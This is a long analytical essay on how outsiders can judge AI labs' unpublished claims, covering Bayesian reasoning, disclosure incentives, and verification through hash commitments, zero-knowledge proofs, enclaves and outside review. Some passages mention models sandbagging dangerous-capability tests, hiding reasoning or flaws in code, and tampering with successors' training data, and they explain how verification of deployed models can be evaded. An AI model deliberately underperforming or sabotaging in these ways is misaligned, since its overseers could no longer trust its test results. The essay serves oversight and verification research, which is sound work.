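The likelihood ratio is the probability that the lab would make the statement if the claim is true, divided by the probability that it would make the same statement if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the statement should not change anyone's mind.

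Suppose a lab announces that an unreleased model has doubled the output of its research staff. Before the announcement, an outsider gave this a 20% chance of being true. The outsider thinks there was only a 60% chance that the lab would announce it if it were true, since the lab might have preferred not to alert rivals, and a 20% chance if it were false. The announcement was therefore three times as likely if the claim is true, so odds of 1 to 4 become 3 to 4, which is a probability of 43%.

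The result depends heavily on the second of those guesses.

| Chance of the announcement if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 | 23% |
| 20% | 3 | 43% |
| 5% | 12 | 75% |

People tend to make this guess too low because they think only of lying. A lab can also announce something false because its staff misjudged their own speed, as the developers in METR's early trial did, or because it treated lines of code as a measure of output. An outsider who is sure that everyone at the lab is honest could still put the chance at 20%.

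The starting odds matter too. Someone who already gave the claim a 50% chance would apply the same ratio of 3 and end at 75%. Two readers can therefore trust a lab equally and still disagree about its announcement, and arguing about the lab's honesty won't resolve their disagreement.

None of these percentages comes from data. They are useful mainly because, to choose them, the outsider has to estimate how often the lab would make the claim if it were false. The earlier record is some help with that estimate. The chance should be low for a benchmark score that any customer can rerun, and much higher for an internal survey.

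The rule also applies when the lab makes no announcement. Anyone who would become more confident after an announcement has to become a little less confident when none comes. In the example, the lab stays quiet 40% of the time if the claim is true and 80% of the time if it is false. The ratio is one half, so the probability falls from 20% to about 11%.

### What silence implies

In some conditions, silence is close to the worst possible news. Milgrom showed in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) that rational buyers should expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to the product. Sanford Grossman made a similar argument the same year.

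Suppose that products vary evenly in quality from 0 to 1. Each seller can show proof of quality or say nothing, but can't fake the proof. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would assume average quality, 0.5. Sellers with quality above 0.5 would then show their proof. Buyers would notice that only the lower half was still silent and would cut their estimate to 0.25, so sellers between 0.25 and 0.5 would show their proof too. This would repeat until only the worst sellers had any reason to stay silent, and buyers would treat silence as a quality of 0.

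*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) starts with an investor considering a company's newly offered shares. The company's officers present an audited financial statement, an earnings forecast and an impressive demonstration of new technology. All three may be accurate, but the officers chose them, and a sceptical investor will wonder what else they could have shown.

In practice, silence is rarely so damning, because buyers often don't know whether the seller has any proof. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied managers who withhold information such as earnings forecasts, even though releasing it would not change the firm's future earnings. If investors can't tell whether a manager has a forecast, a manager with a bad one can hide among those who have none.

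The same scale from 0 to 1 shows how much this helps. Let *p* be the chance that the source has evidence, and let *m* be the quality that readers infer from silence. A source with evidence shows it only if the quality is above *m*. The silent sources are then a mixture of two groups. Those with nothing to show make up 1 − *p* of all sources and have an average quality of 0.5. Those hiding something make up *p* × *m* and have an average quality of *m*/2. For readers to be right on average, *m* has to equal the average quality of the whole mixture, which gives:

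*m* = √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*))

| Chance that the source has evidence | Quality implied by silence | Share of silent sources that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

An outsider who notices a missing result should therefore first ask how likely the lab is to have it. If the lab reported the same test for its last three models, it very probably ran it on the fourth, and leaving it out is a bad sign. If the test is new, expensive or obscure, its absence is weak evidence. Anthropic published staff surveys with several models in a row, so a later card with no survey and no explanation would deserve more suspicion than a card from a lab that had never run one.

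A lab that can't publish its evidence for a reason unrelated to the result, such as a court order, would be silent whatever the result, just like a lab with no evidence. A good reason for secrecy can therefore at most return the reader's estimate to the average of 0.5, though people sometimes react to "we can't tell you" as if it meant the hidden result was better than average.

Disclosure can also harm the source, for example by helping competitors. Robert Verrecchia modelled this case in 1983. Suppose everyone knows the source has the evidence, and disclosing it does harm equal to 0.2 on the quality scale. The source will then stay silent whenever the quality is below 0.4, so the average quality of undisclosed evidence is 0.2. If the harm is 0.5 or more, nobody discloses, and silence carries no information. Publishing a training method would do a lab great harm, so silence about the method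 is almost no evidence of how good the training was. A missing ratio or count is more suspicious because publishing it would do less harm.

"Bad news" in these models means whatever the source doesn't want its audience to believe. A seller wants to look good, but a lab worried about regulation may want its model to look unremarkable, so a missing score on a test of hacking ability might conceal a high result. The reader has to work out what the lab wants before inferring whether a missing score was high or low.

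Labs often publish a conclusion without the scores behind it. The models also leave out this case, since in them a source either proves its quality or discloses nothing. A lab can easily write that "the model performed well in internal testing." If it could also have easily published the scores but didn't, they were probably less impressive than that sentence suggests.

Ordinary readers infer less from silence than the theory recommends. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game. One player knew a number and could reveal it truthfully or stay silent, and a second player had to guess it. The informed player benefited from a high guess, and the guesser from an accurate one. Informed players revealed high numbers and withheld low ones. Many guessers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses.

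The informed players' withholding was strongly related to what they expected the guessers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. The guessers' leniency therefore made withholding worthwhile. This result comes from an experimental game with small stakes, and professional readers of risk reports may well be more suspicious than the players were. But these readers get even less feedback than the players did, because a result that a lab withholds seldom comes out later.

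### Five employees and one internal result

Suppose the outsider hears about the doubled output from five employees instead of from an announcement. Each seems about as trustworthy as the lab, so each statement has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the five had reached their views independently, the ratios would multiply to 3⁵, or 243, and the outsider's probability would rise from 20% to 98%. But if all five are repeating one chart from an internal meeting, the combined ratio is still 3 and the probability should still rise only to 43%.

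Goldman illustrates the mistake with a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Counting the followers adds no evidence, even though each is as reliable as the guru. More generally, a second person's agreement adds no evidence if that person is as likely to agree with the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right. Someone who repeats 40% of what colleagues say, without regard to its truth, adds no more evidence than someone who repeats all of it.

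A second employee's endorsement does add evidence if they might have caught an error. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The employee may have reached the conclusion by another route, such as a different experiment, or they may have looked for ways the first result could be wrong and ruled them out. Suppose an employee who examined the raw data would endorse the finding 90% of the time if it were true and 45% of the time if it were false. Their endorsement has a ratio of 2, which brings the combined ratio to 6 and the probability to 60%.

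The five employees' accounts still make it very likely that the internal result exists, since five people would rarely invent the same chart. Likewise, Mills's many sources at Anthropic and OpenAI are strong evidence that employees are worried, but weaker evidence that the unreleased models are hard to control, because readers can't tell how many separate tests the sources had seen. A reporter could help by asking each source how they know and printing the number of separate answers.

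Repetition outside the lab adds even less. A claim may pass from an employee to a friend, then to a newsletter and a conference talk, and an outsider who comes across it four times may feel that four people have confirmed it. Goldman makes the same point about rumours.

Advocates sometimes also claim that people inside a lab privately agree with them. But advocates tend to talk to sympathetic employees, who may agree out of politeness, and they benefit from seeming to have powerful allies. An advocate who reports that insiders disagree with them is somewhat more credible, though they may have reasons to sound embattled.

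Likelihood ratios also show how much a lab gains by picking one true result from many, as companies could on Chatbot Arena. Suppose a model passes a test 80% of the time if it has some ability and 5% of the time if it doesn't. If the lab names one test in advance and the model passes, the ratio is 80/5, or 16, and an outsider's belief that the model has the ability should rise from 20% to 80%. Now suppose the lab runs 20 such tests privately and tells the public about one that the model passed. If the tests are independent, a model without the ability would pass at least one 64% of the time, and a model with the ability almost always would. The ratio falls to about 1.6, and the outsider's belief should rise only from 20% to 28%.

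Results from tests of the same model are usually correlated, so reporting only the best of 20 real tests would mislead less than reporting only the best of 20 independent ones. The lab can mislead listeners in the same way without intending to, if 20 teams each try something and only the successful one reports its result. Publishing the number of tests would correct most of the problem without disclosing anything about the model.

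### Who gains from the statement

Goldman's test about interests is the easiest of his tests to apply to unpublished findings, because outsiders can usually find out who pays whom. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

The likelihood ratio shows how much that difference could matter. If both groups studied equally good drugs and the nonprofit studies were right, 62% of the drugs deserved to be spared an unfavourable conclusion. The company studies spared 95%. Even if they spared every deserving drug, they must also have spared 33 of the 38 undeserving ones in each hundred, or 87%. A company study without an unfavourable conclusion would then have a likelihood ratio of at most 1.15, which is almost no evidence in the drug's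 favour. The true ratio is probably higher, since companies may fund studies of their more promising drugs.

It is harder to say what a frontier lab wants to exaggerate, because it addresses several audiences at once.

| Statement | Who might reward it, true or false | When it runs against the lab's interest |
|---|---|---|
| The model is extremely capable | Investors, customers and recruits | When it triggers costly safeguards under the lab's own policy |
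| The model is dangerous | Investors who take danger as a sign of power, and officials if the lab wants rules that burden rivals | When the lab gives up sales because of it |
| The model is safe | Customers, regulators and the lab's own staff | Seldom, except perhaps when the lab is asking for a general slowdown |
| AI is greatly speeding up our research | Investors | When regulators or the lab's policy treat speed as a warning sign |
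| The new model is only a modest improvement | Regulators and worried staff | When investors expected a leap |
| We made a mistake | Readers who admire candour, if the mistake is small | When it is serious enough to cost customers |

A lab's statement against its own interest is strong evidence because the lab is much more likely to make it if it is true than if it is false, even if it is unlikely to make it in either case. If a lab would admit a serious safety failure 20% of the time when one had happened and 2% of the time when none had, its admission multiplies the odds of a failure by 10. If it would call its model safe 90% of the time when the model was safe and 45% of the time when it wasn't, its reassurance only doubles the odds that the model is safe.

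A lab's incentives can change from one document to the next. Anthropic's June essay for general readers gave large figures for staff output and merged code. Its August risk report, where a high figure would have been a warning sign, put the speed-up below twofold. The figures measure different things and don't conflict, but both sets lean in the direction one would expect from their audiences. A reader can allow for that by treating the essay's figures as probably too high and the report's as probably too low.

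A statement can hurt a lab with one audience and help it with another. Anthropic's remark that the unreleased Model 2 brought a smaller gain than the earlier jump to Mythos might disappoint investors and calm regulators. An outsider who doesn't know which audience mattered more to Anthropic shouldn't give the remark extra weight as a statement against interest.

How a lab acts on a claim is often better evidence than the claim itself. Calling a model dangerous while selling it costs little and may even be good advertising. Keeping the model off the market costs the lab revenue the whole time, so Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview was better evidence that the company believed its warning than the wording of the announcement was. Even a costly action shows only sincerity, and the company could have believed the warning and been wrong. If it was short of computing power, the restriction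 would also have cost it less revenue than it appeared to.

Employees' interests may differ from the lab's. Those with shares gain if investors are impressed. A safety researcher gains standing by finding something alarming, and a source who has lost an argument inside the company may hope to win it in the press. Outside critics also have careers and reputations at stake, so a motive on one side doesn't show which side is right.

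### Reasons that must stay secret

Jessica Taylor's 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam* objects to secret evidence that human-level AI is near. An AI organisation had said that such an AI would probably arrive within 20 years, but that many of its reasons were secret because publishing them would help people build it sooner. A colleague of Taylor's called this a very good lie, since nobody could disprove it, and Taylor thought a lie was the most likely explanation. The essay also argues that predictions of imminent AI attract money, so people will make them with or without good grounds, and without necessarily lying consciously.

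Bayes' rule supports the first half of this objection. An organisation might say what this one said whether it had excellent secret reasons or none. If it would be about equally likely to say it in either case, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and outsiders should become neither more nor less confident in the claim. To conclude that the organisation is probably running a scam, Taylor also needs the premise that organisations like this seldom have such reasons. Taylor's evidence about funding gives that premise some support, but funders also reward people who turn out to be right.

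AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected, so a forecast of 20 years looks much more plausible now than it did in 2019. But this is little evidence that the secret reasons were good, because anyone could have reached the same forecast from published results, which already showed larger models steadily improving.

An organisation with good private grounds can usually make a series of correct public predictions, which one without them can't. If it expects a jump in ability within a year, it can name a public benchmark, a score and a date, which would reveal very little about its methods. One correct prediction might be luck, but a series would give outsiders a track record to judge it by, like that of Goldman's astronomer. An organisation that keeps citing secret reasons and never makes such a prediction deserves most of Taylor's suspicion.

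### Can insiders judge their own results?

A sincere insider with good data can still misread it. Some lab employees say that safety researchers at the labs have badly distorted judgment. In their account, the company rewards work that helps its products, and staff have little incentive to think about how a method that works today might fail later. They also say that these researchers trust what they can observe over abstract arguments and overrate the knowledge that only insiders have. As evidence, these critics say that typical lab staff often underestimate how fast models will improve and how alarming the models' failures will be.

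This evidence is weaker than it sounds, since most people outside the labs have also underestimated how fast models would improve. The critics also come largely from a community with strong views about AI risk, and some of them accept that this community distorts judgment in the opposite direction. That doesn't mean the truth lies halfway between, because someone can make almost any position look moderate by choosing the extremes on either side of it.

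If a lab's unreleased models behave much worse than its public ones, its staff may sincerely call a public model very well aligned because they are used to worse. Outsiders who take the phrase as an absolute judgment will be more reassured than they should be.

Access to secret information may itself affect judgment. Daniel Ellsberg, the defence analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, warned Henry Kissinger that people with access to secret intelligence soon stop learning from anyone without it. They keep wondering what the other person would say with the same information, and eventually stop listening. Ellsberg thought it took two or three years to discover how often the secret information was incomplete or wrong, and many lab employees have not been in their jobs that long.

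Who joins a lab also matters. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who already expect rapid progress are more likely to enter the field, so experts will forecast earlier dates than equally well-informed people chosen at random. In the old forecasts it examined, researchers working on human-level AI expected it about two decades sooner than other AI researchers did. AI Impacts admitted that expertise might explain the difference instead. Recent progress favours that explanation, or at least shows that selecting optimists doesn't guarantee overly optimistic forecasts. The argument is still a reason not to treat agreement among colleagues as independent confirmation, since the lab may have hired people who already agreed.

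Mizrahi goes much further in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, arguing that experts suffer from much the same cognitive biases as novices. If so, an insider's opinion would deserve little extra weight just because it comes from an expert. But this is a better argument against trusting insiders' interpretations than against trusting their measurements, because even a biased researcher who has seen a test score knows something that an unbiased outsider who hasn't seen it doesn't.

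### Why defer at all

Ignoring unpublished findings altogether means setting every likelihood ratio at 1, which is a strong claim about labs and probably a false one. Labs' published benchmark scores have mostly held up, and Shlegeris's guess of a 2.5-month lead implies that insiders know some true and useful things before others do. In the first example, if the ratio of 3 was right, staying at 20% would be as much of an error as believing the lab outright.

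Hardwig's warning also applies to people who prefer to work things out for themselves. An outsider who rejects a lab's result must rely on older public models, published papers and intuition, all of which may be out of date. Outsiders also have biases, and nobody reviews their reasoning.

But Hardwig's case for deference is strongest when other experts can correct the speaker, and when the evidence is private, only people inside the lab can do that. It therefore makes sense to defer most on what the lab directly observed, less on its interpretation, and least on its predictions.

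Leike's January essay on alignment at Anthropic reported that agentic misalignment had almost vanished from the company's automated audits. An outsider could be 90% confident of this, since Leike was in a position to know and many colleagues could have contradicted a false number. Whether the model would behave as well outside a test is a matter of interpretation. The essay's broadest claim was that alignment can be solved. Someone who had given that a 30% chance might reasonably move to 35%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, because a person in Leike's job could easily have come to believe it whether or not it was true.

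## How a lab can prove a result without publishing it

How far outsiders should change their mind based on a lab's statement depends on how likely they think the lab was to say something false. For some claims, though, the lab can supply evidence that would convince even a reader who assumed it was lying, while keeping the model, the data or the method secret. The methods for doing this require different amounts of trust. Anyone can check a formal mathematical proof on an ordinary computer, while a result from a protected chip is only as reliable as the chip's manufacturer and whoever physically controls the machine.

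### Results that carry their own proof

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. It came from an unreleased model and proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Nobody outside the company could try the model, but verifying the mathematics doesn't require access to it, because a computer can check the proof.

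In a proof checker such as Lean, the author writes the theorem and every step of the argument in a formal language. A small program then checks that each step follows from earlier steps or from accepted axioms. Readers have to trust that program rather than the author, and they have to read the theorem to check that it matches the announcement. Lean can also list every assumption behind a proof, including the placeholder that stands in for a missing step, so a lab can't hide a gap in a long proof.

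The proof doesn't show how OpenAI found it. OpenAI says about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. Live Science reported in September that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work, and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. The proof is equally valid whoever is right, but to settle the dispute, outsiders would need the training data, prompts and logs, all of which OpenAI holds.

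A month later OpenAI released far more mathematics from a model that the public could not use. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had posted 722 papers, which mathematicians advising it called "the beginning, not the completion". The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the papers came with proof code. Mathematicians have to check the others by reading them. According to *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026), OpenAI cautioned in notes accompanying the release that results without a formal version might contain mistakes.

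Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of the papers for errors in less than 24 hours. Nobody can read 722 papers in a day, so the three withdrawals don't establish an error rate. But these errors would probably have lasted much longer if OpenAI had announced only that its model had made progress on several hundred problems.

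OpenAI's statements about the model's success rate are harder to check. The papers cover 372 problems, and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it gave the model about 4,000, which would be a success rate of roughly 9%. OpenAI also estimated that each result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The company deserves credit for disclosing how many problems it tried, which labs often leave out, but outsiders can't tell whether the true number was 4,000 or 40,000. They can be more confident that a model did most of the work, because a company probably couldn't have secretly employed enough mathematicians to produce all those results.

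A few other kinds of result can be checked by anyone who receives them. A software maintainer who gets a file that crashes a program can run the program on it and see the crash. Anthropic's November papers on lattice cryptography came with machine-checked proofs. To provide such a proof, a lab mainly has to write a formal version, which models can now do, and give up the secrecy of the result itself. Most unpublished findings don't take this form, though. No theorem could establish that a model behaves well when nobody is watching, or that a company's staff work four times as fast as before.

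### Setting the model fresh problems

In 1535 Antonio Maria Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia to a contest in which each set the other thirty problems. All of Fior's problems required solving a type of cubic equation that almost nobody could solve. Tartaglia, who had worked out a method shortly before, solved all thirty and kept the method to himself.

A lab can demonstrate a secret model in much the same way. Outsiders write new problems, the lab runs the model, and the outsiders see only its answers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did something close to this in July 2025, using unreleased models on the six new problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Both reported 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The contest's coordinators graded DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI chose three former medallists to grade its own. Both companies published their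 answers, so others could re-mark them. Readers still had to trust the companies that no human had helped and that the models had kept to the time limit.

Fresh problems rule out memorised answers from training, but they don't show how much the lab spent on each problem or how many answers it threw away. A short deadline and a large number of problems both reduce these worries. A model that solves ten out of ten could plausibly have a true success rate of only 74%, since at that rate it would get a perfect score one time in twenty. For thirty out of thirty, the equivalent rate is about 90%.

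The lab should also announce the test before it starts, because otherwise it can take five tests and mention only the one that went well.

Challenge tests work only for claims that a model *can* do something. If a lab says that its model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, the model's failure on a test is weak support, because the lab may not have tried hard to make it succeed, and the model might have failed on purpose. Challenge tests also can't measure how fast a company's research is going. A test could show that an unreleased model completes a two-day engineering task in an hour, but outsiders would still have to guess how much of the staff's work consists of such tasks.

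The main burden falls on the people who write the questions. Hard, original questions take experts a long time to write, and each can be used only once because the lab has then seen it. This is especially difficult for government testers, whose questions about weapons may be secret.

### Hash commitments

To prove later that it knew something today, a lab can use a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short code.

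1. The lab writes a document *m*, such as a prediction or a test result.
2. It adds a long random string *r* and computes the code *c* = *H*(*r*, *m*), where *H* is the hash function.
3. It publishes *c* somewhere it can't later alter.
4. When secrecy is no longer necessary, it publishes *r* and *m*, and anyone can compute the code again to see whether it matches.

The random string prevents guessing. Suppose the document contained only the words "speed-up: 1.97". An outsider could compute the code for every number from 0.01 to 10.00 and find the match almost instantly, since there are only a thousand to try. If the lab adds a random 256-bit string, the outsider has to guess that too, which is practically impossible.

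The lab can't realistically swap the document either. It would have to prepare two versions in advance, perhaps one in which the model passed a test and one in which it failed, and find wordings that give both the same code. For a good hash function with a 224-bit code, this takes around 2^112 attempts, far more than all the world's computers could make.

Anthropic used this method for unpatched software flaws found by Mythos Preview. In April, over 99% of the flaws the model had found were unpatched, so the company could describe very few of them. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They published codes for 15 documents, including ones on web browser exploits, a way past a smartphone's lock screen and flaws in cryptography libraries. They promised to replace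 each code with the document itself within 135 days of reporting the flaw. In a footnote, they conceded that the codes prove nothing about the files' contents and that the files "could be empty".

On July 17, Anthropic's post still showed all 15 codes and none of the documents. The documents weren't necessarily late, because the 135 days for a flaw the company reported on the day of the post ended on August 20.

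Anthropic has also released the files behind some of the codes in a second, much larger collection. In May, Anthropic (2026) launched a public ledger with one code for each software flaw it had reported or planned to report. At first, readers see only the code and a date. Anthropic adds the severity after it has told the software's maintainers, and names the project when the disclosure period ends. Readers can then download the full file and check it against the code, using the instructions in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

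The version Anthropic (2026) posted on November 2 has 7,349 entries. It lists public security advisories for about a hundred opened findings, including a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that the April post had described. By then maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to them. A patch is better evidence than a matching code, because a maintainer who fixes a flaw has usually confirmed that it exists.

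Progress in opening the codes has been slow. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 27 revealed findings about three weeks after the ledger's launch. Another ten were still sealed although they had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit, and 168 more were due to reach it within a month. Together these total 205, about twice the number with public advisories in November. The comparison is rough, because some revealed findings may have no advisory and Anthropic's policy allows extensions. Garrity also noticed that several patches came out before Anthropic had reported the flaws. Other people may have found those flaws first, and a hash commitment can't show who did.

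The ledger is also weaker evidence of dates than Anthropic first suggested. In May, Anthropic presented it as a way to prove when it had committed to a finding. In the November version, Anthropic warns that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date the company computed the code or first listed it. The earliest copy of the page saved by someone outside Anthropic is therefore a safer guide to the date.

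Anthropic's list of what goes into each file doesn't include a random string. Leaving it out hardly matters for the ledger, since nobody could guess a long technical description word for word, but it would be a serious mistake for a short document that someone could guess, such as a single test score.

### Committing to every outcome

A lab can abuse hash commitments by making many of them and opening only the one that turns out well. Suppose it wants to appear able to predict its next model's score on a public benchmark. It writes ten predictions, one for each ten-point range, and has ten employees each post the hash of one. When the score arrives, the employee with the correct prediction opens it and the other nine say nothing. The lab could have done this without any ability to predict the score, so the opened prediction is not evidence of that ability.

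The remedy is for the lab to state in advance how many commitments it is making, what each is about and when it will open them. Outsiders should then count any code that stays sealed past its date as a failed prediction. A simpler option is to put all the predictions in one document with one code, so that the lab can't open only the correct one.

Anthropic's ledger partly does this. The company never removes a code, and it marks those it withdraws. But if it withdraws an entry before revealing the finding, readers see only the code and the date, and can't tell whether the reason was a false alarm, a duplicate or an edited file. Three of the dashboard's totals fell between October and November, mostly because Anthropic discovered that many of the findings it had reported were duplicates. The number of codes in a ledger is therefore a poor measure of how much a lab has found.

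Hash commitments take very little effort, and labs could use them much more widely. For example, when Anthropic publishes a risk report, it could also publish a hash of the private version. If the private version ever came out, readers could use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it since, though the report could still be wrong.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a hash commitment, outsiders learn nothing useful until the lab opens the document. A zero-knowledge proof lets them check a statement about the document while it stays sealed. For a test score, the lab first publishes a code *c* for the model's weights *W*. It then proves a statement of this form:

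there are weights *W* with code *c* that give the answers *y* to the questions *x*, and *y* earns the score *s*

Readers learn the code, the score and perhaps the questions, but nothing else about the weights.

The proof works by turning the computation into equations between polynomials. If the lab altered any step, two polynomials that should be identical would differ. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so if a verifier compares them at one random point out of *p*, the chance of missing the difference is at most *d*/*p*. With a degree of one million and about 2^61 possible points, that is less than one in a trillion. In a type of proof called a zkSNARK, the software derives the random point from a hash of the lab's committed work, so nobody has to send the lab a point and the lab can't choose a convenient one. A zkSNARK is also short and quick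 to check, even for an enormous computation.

In 2024 Tobin South and colleagues used zkSNARKs to prove how models performed on test data. ZkAudit, a system from the same year, extended the idea to training, so a developer could answer questions about its training data and model while keeping both secret. Both demonstrations used models far smaller than those frontier labs sell.

Researchers have since concentrated on proving which model produced an answer. *NANOZK* points out that a provider could otherwise substitute a cheaper model, reduce the model's numerical precision or send back a stored response without customers noticing. Its system proves each layer of the model separately. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, addresses the same worry with a proof that keeps the model's parameters private.

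The main obstacle has been the amount of computation required. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint that reported a proving time of 150 seconds per token (a word or part of one) for a small open model on a single processor core. At that speed, proving a 500-token answer would take almost 21 hours. The startup Attestable has since announced a faster system that runs on a graphics chip. Its early version handled at most 16,000 tokens and rounded some of the model's calculations to whole numbers, so its proofs were about a slightly different model from the one a lab normally runs.

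In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for proving which model produced a response. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. Customers could then detect a routing service that had secretly switched models to save money, or an attacker who had tampered with the output. Anthropic thinks such proofs could also help verify that developers are complying with limits on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. This is a large improvement since February, when Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, still considered zero-knowledge methods thousands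 of times slower than running the model.

A 70-fold overhead is too much for everyday use but may be acceptable for an important test. A lab that spends $1,000 on computing for a safety evaluation could prove the score for less than $100,000, which is little for a company with billions in revenue.

Some checks need less computation, but they offer less certainty or less secrecy. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) propose lighter proofs because they consider the computation for full ones prohibitive. *TOPLOC* records small fingerprints of a model's internal calculations, which another provider can check with a fraction of the computation of the original run. That provider needs its own copy of the model, so the method suits open models much better than one a lab is keeping secret.

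### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave, a protected part of a chip, replaces most of the mathematics with trust in hardware. It encrypts what it is working on so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip computes a hash of the program it has loaded and signs it with a key the manufacturer built in. An outsider who checks the signature knows which program produced the result, as long as the key is still secret.

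Enclaves are especially useful when both sides have information to protect. A government may not want a lab to see its questions about weapons, and the lab won't hand over its weights. Both can check that the program inside the enclave will release only the score, then send their files in encrypted form. *Attestable Audits*, a 2025 paper by Christoph Schnabl and colleagues, demonstrated this with standard tests on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. The nonprofit OpenMined has also run a pilot with Anthropic and the British institute that later tested Mythos Preview. The pilot used stand-ins for the secret model and questions, so it showed that the arrangement could work but produced no finding about a frontier model.

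Enclaves add much less computing time than zero-knowledge proofs. In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues measured how much an enclave slows Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI. The slowdown was below about 7% for typical queries and close to zero for the largest models they tested.

| Method | Running cost compared with plain use | Total for a test that normally costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proofs, early 2026 | Thousands of times | Millions of dollars |
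| FlashProve, November 2026 | 70 to 95 times | $70,000 to $95,000 |
| Enclave on an H100, 2024 | Up to about 1.07 times | Up to about $1,070 |

(The totals assume that cost rises in proportion to running time. They leave out the engineers' time, which could easily be the largest expense for an enclave.)

Enclaves have a security problem that is worse for AI labs than for most users. They are good at keeping out hackers who attack over a network, but here an outsider has to worry about the machine's owner. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a computer's memory. It extracted secret keys from enclaves on Intel and AMD processors and could also undermine Nvidia's protection. A lab that ran the test in its own data centre could in principle do the same and forge the result. It is safer to use a machine in a building that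 neither the lab nor the tester controls, although both then have to trust whoever runs the building.

### What a proved score leaves open

Zero-knowledge proofs and enclaves can both establish that a certain program produced a certain result from certain inputs, but not that the inputs were accurate. Anthropic could have proved that 130 sealed survey answers had a geometric mean of about four. That would have removed the need to trust its arithmetic, which nobody disputed, but not the doubts about whether staff can judge their own speed. Any errors in their answers would have carried through to the proven result.

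Proving a result does not make an unsuitable test more informative. Even if DeepMind had proved Gemini 2.5 Pro's biology and chemistry scores, readers would not have known what score should worry them.

A lab can also prove a low score that it got by not trying very hard. DeepMind got very different scores for AI research ability depending on whether it allowed one attempt at each task or several, and a proof of either score would be valid. For tests of dangerous abilities, outsiders therefore need to know how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use and whether safeguards were switched on. They also need someone competent to judge whether a determined attacker could do better.

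When a high score is desirable, a lab may instead be tempted to inflate it. A model's output is usually partly random, so the lab could run a test a hundred times and prove only the best result. It can rule this out by committing to the model and settings before letting an outsider choose the random numbers.

The hardest thing to prove is that the tested model is the one the lab uses. *NANOZK* and FlashProve help customers check this, because a customer receives the model's responses and can demand a proof for each. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes the same use for auditors, who could check whether a running model is the one that third parties evaluated or a later version to which their results no longer apply. In internal deployment, however, only the lab's staff receive the responses. A lab could prove an excellent safety score for one model while its researchers used another all day,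 the way Anthropic's researchers use Model 2.

Spot checks could make internal proofs affordable. If the lab kept a sealed log of every request and outsiders picked one in a thousand for a FlashProve-style proof, the lab's computing costs for running models would rise by about 7 to 10%. If a different model had handled 5% of the logged requests, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. But the lab writes the log, so it could run a secret model without logging it. Outsiders would need access to the data centres to rule that out.

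## Relying on outside reviewers who have seen the evidence

A lab cannot prove why its research sped up or that its safety tests were hard enough. To make such claims more credible, it can show its private evidence to an independent reviewer, who then publishes a judgment. Readers still have to trust the reviewer, so they need to know how much the reviewer saw and how freely they could report it.

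### How a private review works

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model hiding flaws in code or tampering with its successors' training data. Its case relied on three general claims about Opus 4: the model was unreliable on long, complex tasks, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it probably had no stable dangerous goals.

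Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of the report, an internal team's draft critique of it, samples of data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 remained below one of the company's danger thresholds. Outsiders rarely see an internal critique, which can show a reviewer where the company's own staff think the argument is weak.

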